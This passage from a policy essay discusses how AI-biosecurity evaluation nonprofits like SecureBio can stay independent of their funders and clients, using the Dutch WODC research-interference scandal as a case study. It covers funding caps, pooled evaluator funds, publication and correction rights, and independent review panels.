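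Formal rules separating a research team from its funder may achieve very little. The Dutch ministry had a protocol that banned officials from ordering changes to WODC research. Before the scandal, fewer than a quarter of the centre's researchers knew its contents well, and officials got round it by making suggestions. They might ask for a revision on "methodological" grounds, or invite a junior researcher to a private meeting with a senior director. SecureBio's separate budgets are a stronger barrier, because a team that receives none of the money has less to lose. Its staff would still need to know whom to tell if a client pressured them.

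A limit on each funder's share would reduce dependence, but it could also block much of the replacement money. Suppose a nonprofit with a $4 million budget gets $2.4 million from one foundation and the rest from several smaller donors. The foundation leaves, the smaller donors stay, and a government agency offers to replace the whole grant. If the board refuses to take more than 30% of the nonprofit's income from any one government, the nonprofit can accept only about $686,000 of the offer. Its budget would fall to $2.29 million, a 43% cut.

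The board could suspend the limit in an emergency, but that is when the nonprofit would find it hardest to stand up to a client. The limit should also count all of one government's agencies together, since the same administration can pressure each of them.

A pooled fund might do more to keep evaluators independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, so that evaluators don't depend on the firm they are testing. Governments could contribute on the same terms. But the proposal would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies run, so an outside body would have to choose the evaluators.

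The right to publish protects a nonprofit against a client that buries or edits its work, but the nonprofit should also have the right to correct the client in public. The Dutch ministry once announced that its approach to serious crime had reduced reoffending, on the basis of a WODC report that had found no such causal link. Publishing the full report wouldn't have corrected that impression, because most people would have read only the announcement.

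Publication rights also don't help when no client will pay to study a question. If CAISI never orders a study of what it overlooks, SecureBio needs other money to do one. A nonprofit with some general support could set aside a fixed share of it each year for questions its clients had turned down, and publish a list of those questions.

Outside review works only if the reviewers are independent and are involved early enough. Each WODC study had a supervisory committee, usually chaired by a professor, but justice officials sat on the committees too. One official used "track changes" to mark conclusions to be rewritten, and the committee refused. About 8% of the centre's researchers and 11% of outside researchers had seen a committee's membership changed for policy reasons. The committees also missed whatever officials did before the committees first met or after the study ended.

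A review panel for an AI-biosecurity contract should see the draft statement of work before the nonprofit signs it, stay in place until the results are out, and have no members from the client. For private tests, the reviewers would have to sign confidentiality agreements. Reviewers would also be hard to find, because many of the people who can judge a virology benchmark already work for the institutes, the AI companies or nonprofits with the same donors. A statistician or clinical virologist from outside the field could still check the sampling, the answer key and whether the conclusions follow from the scores.
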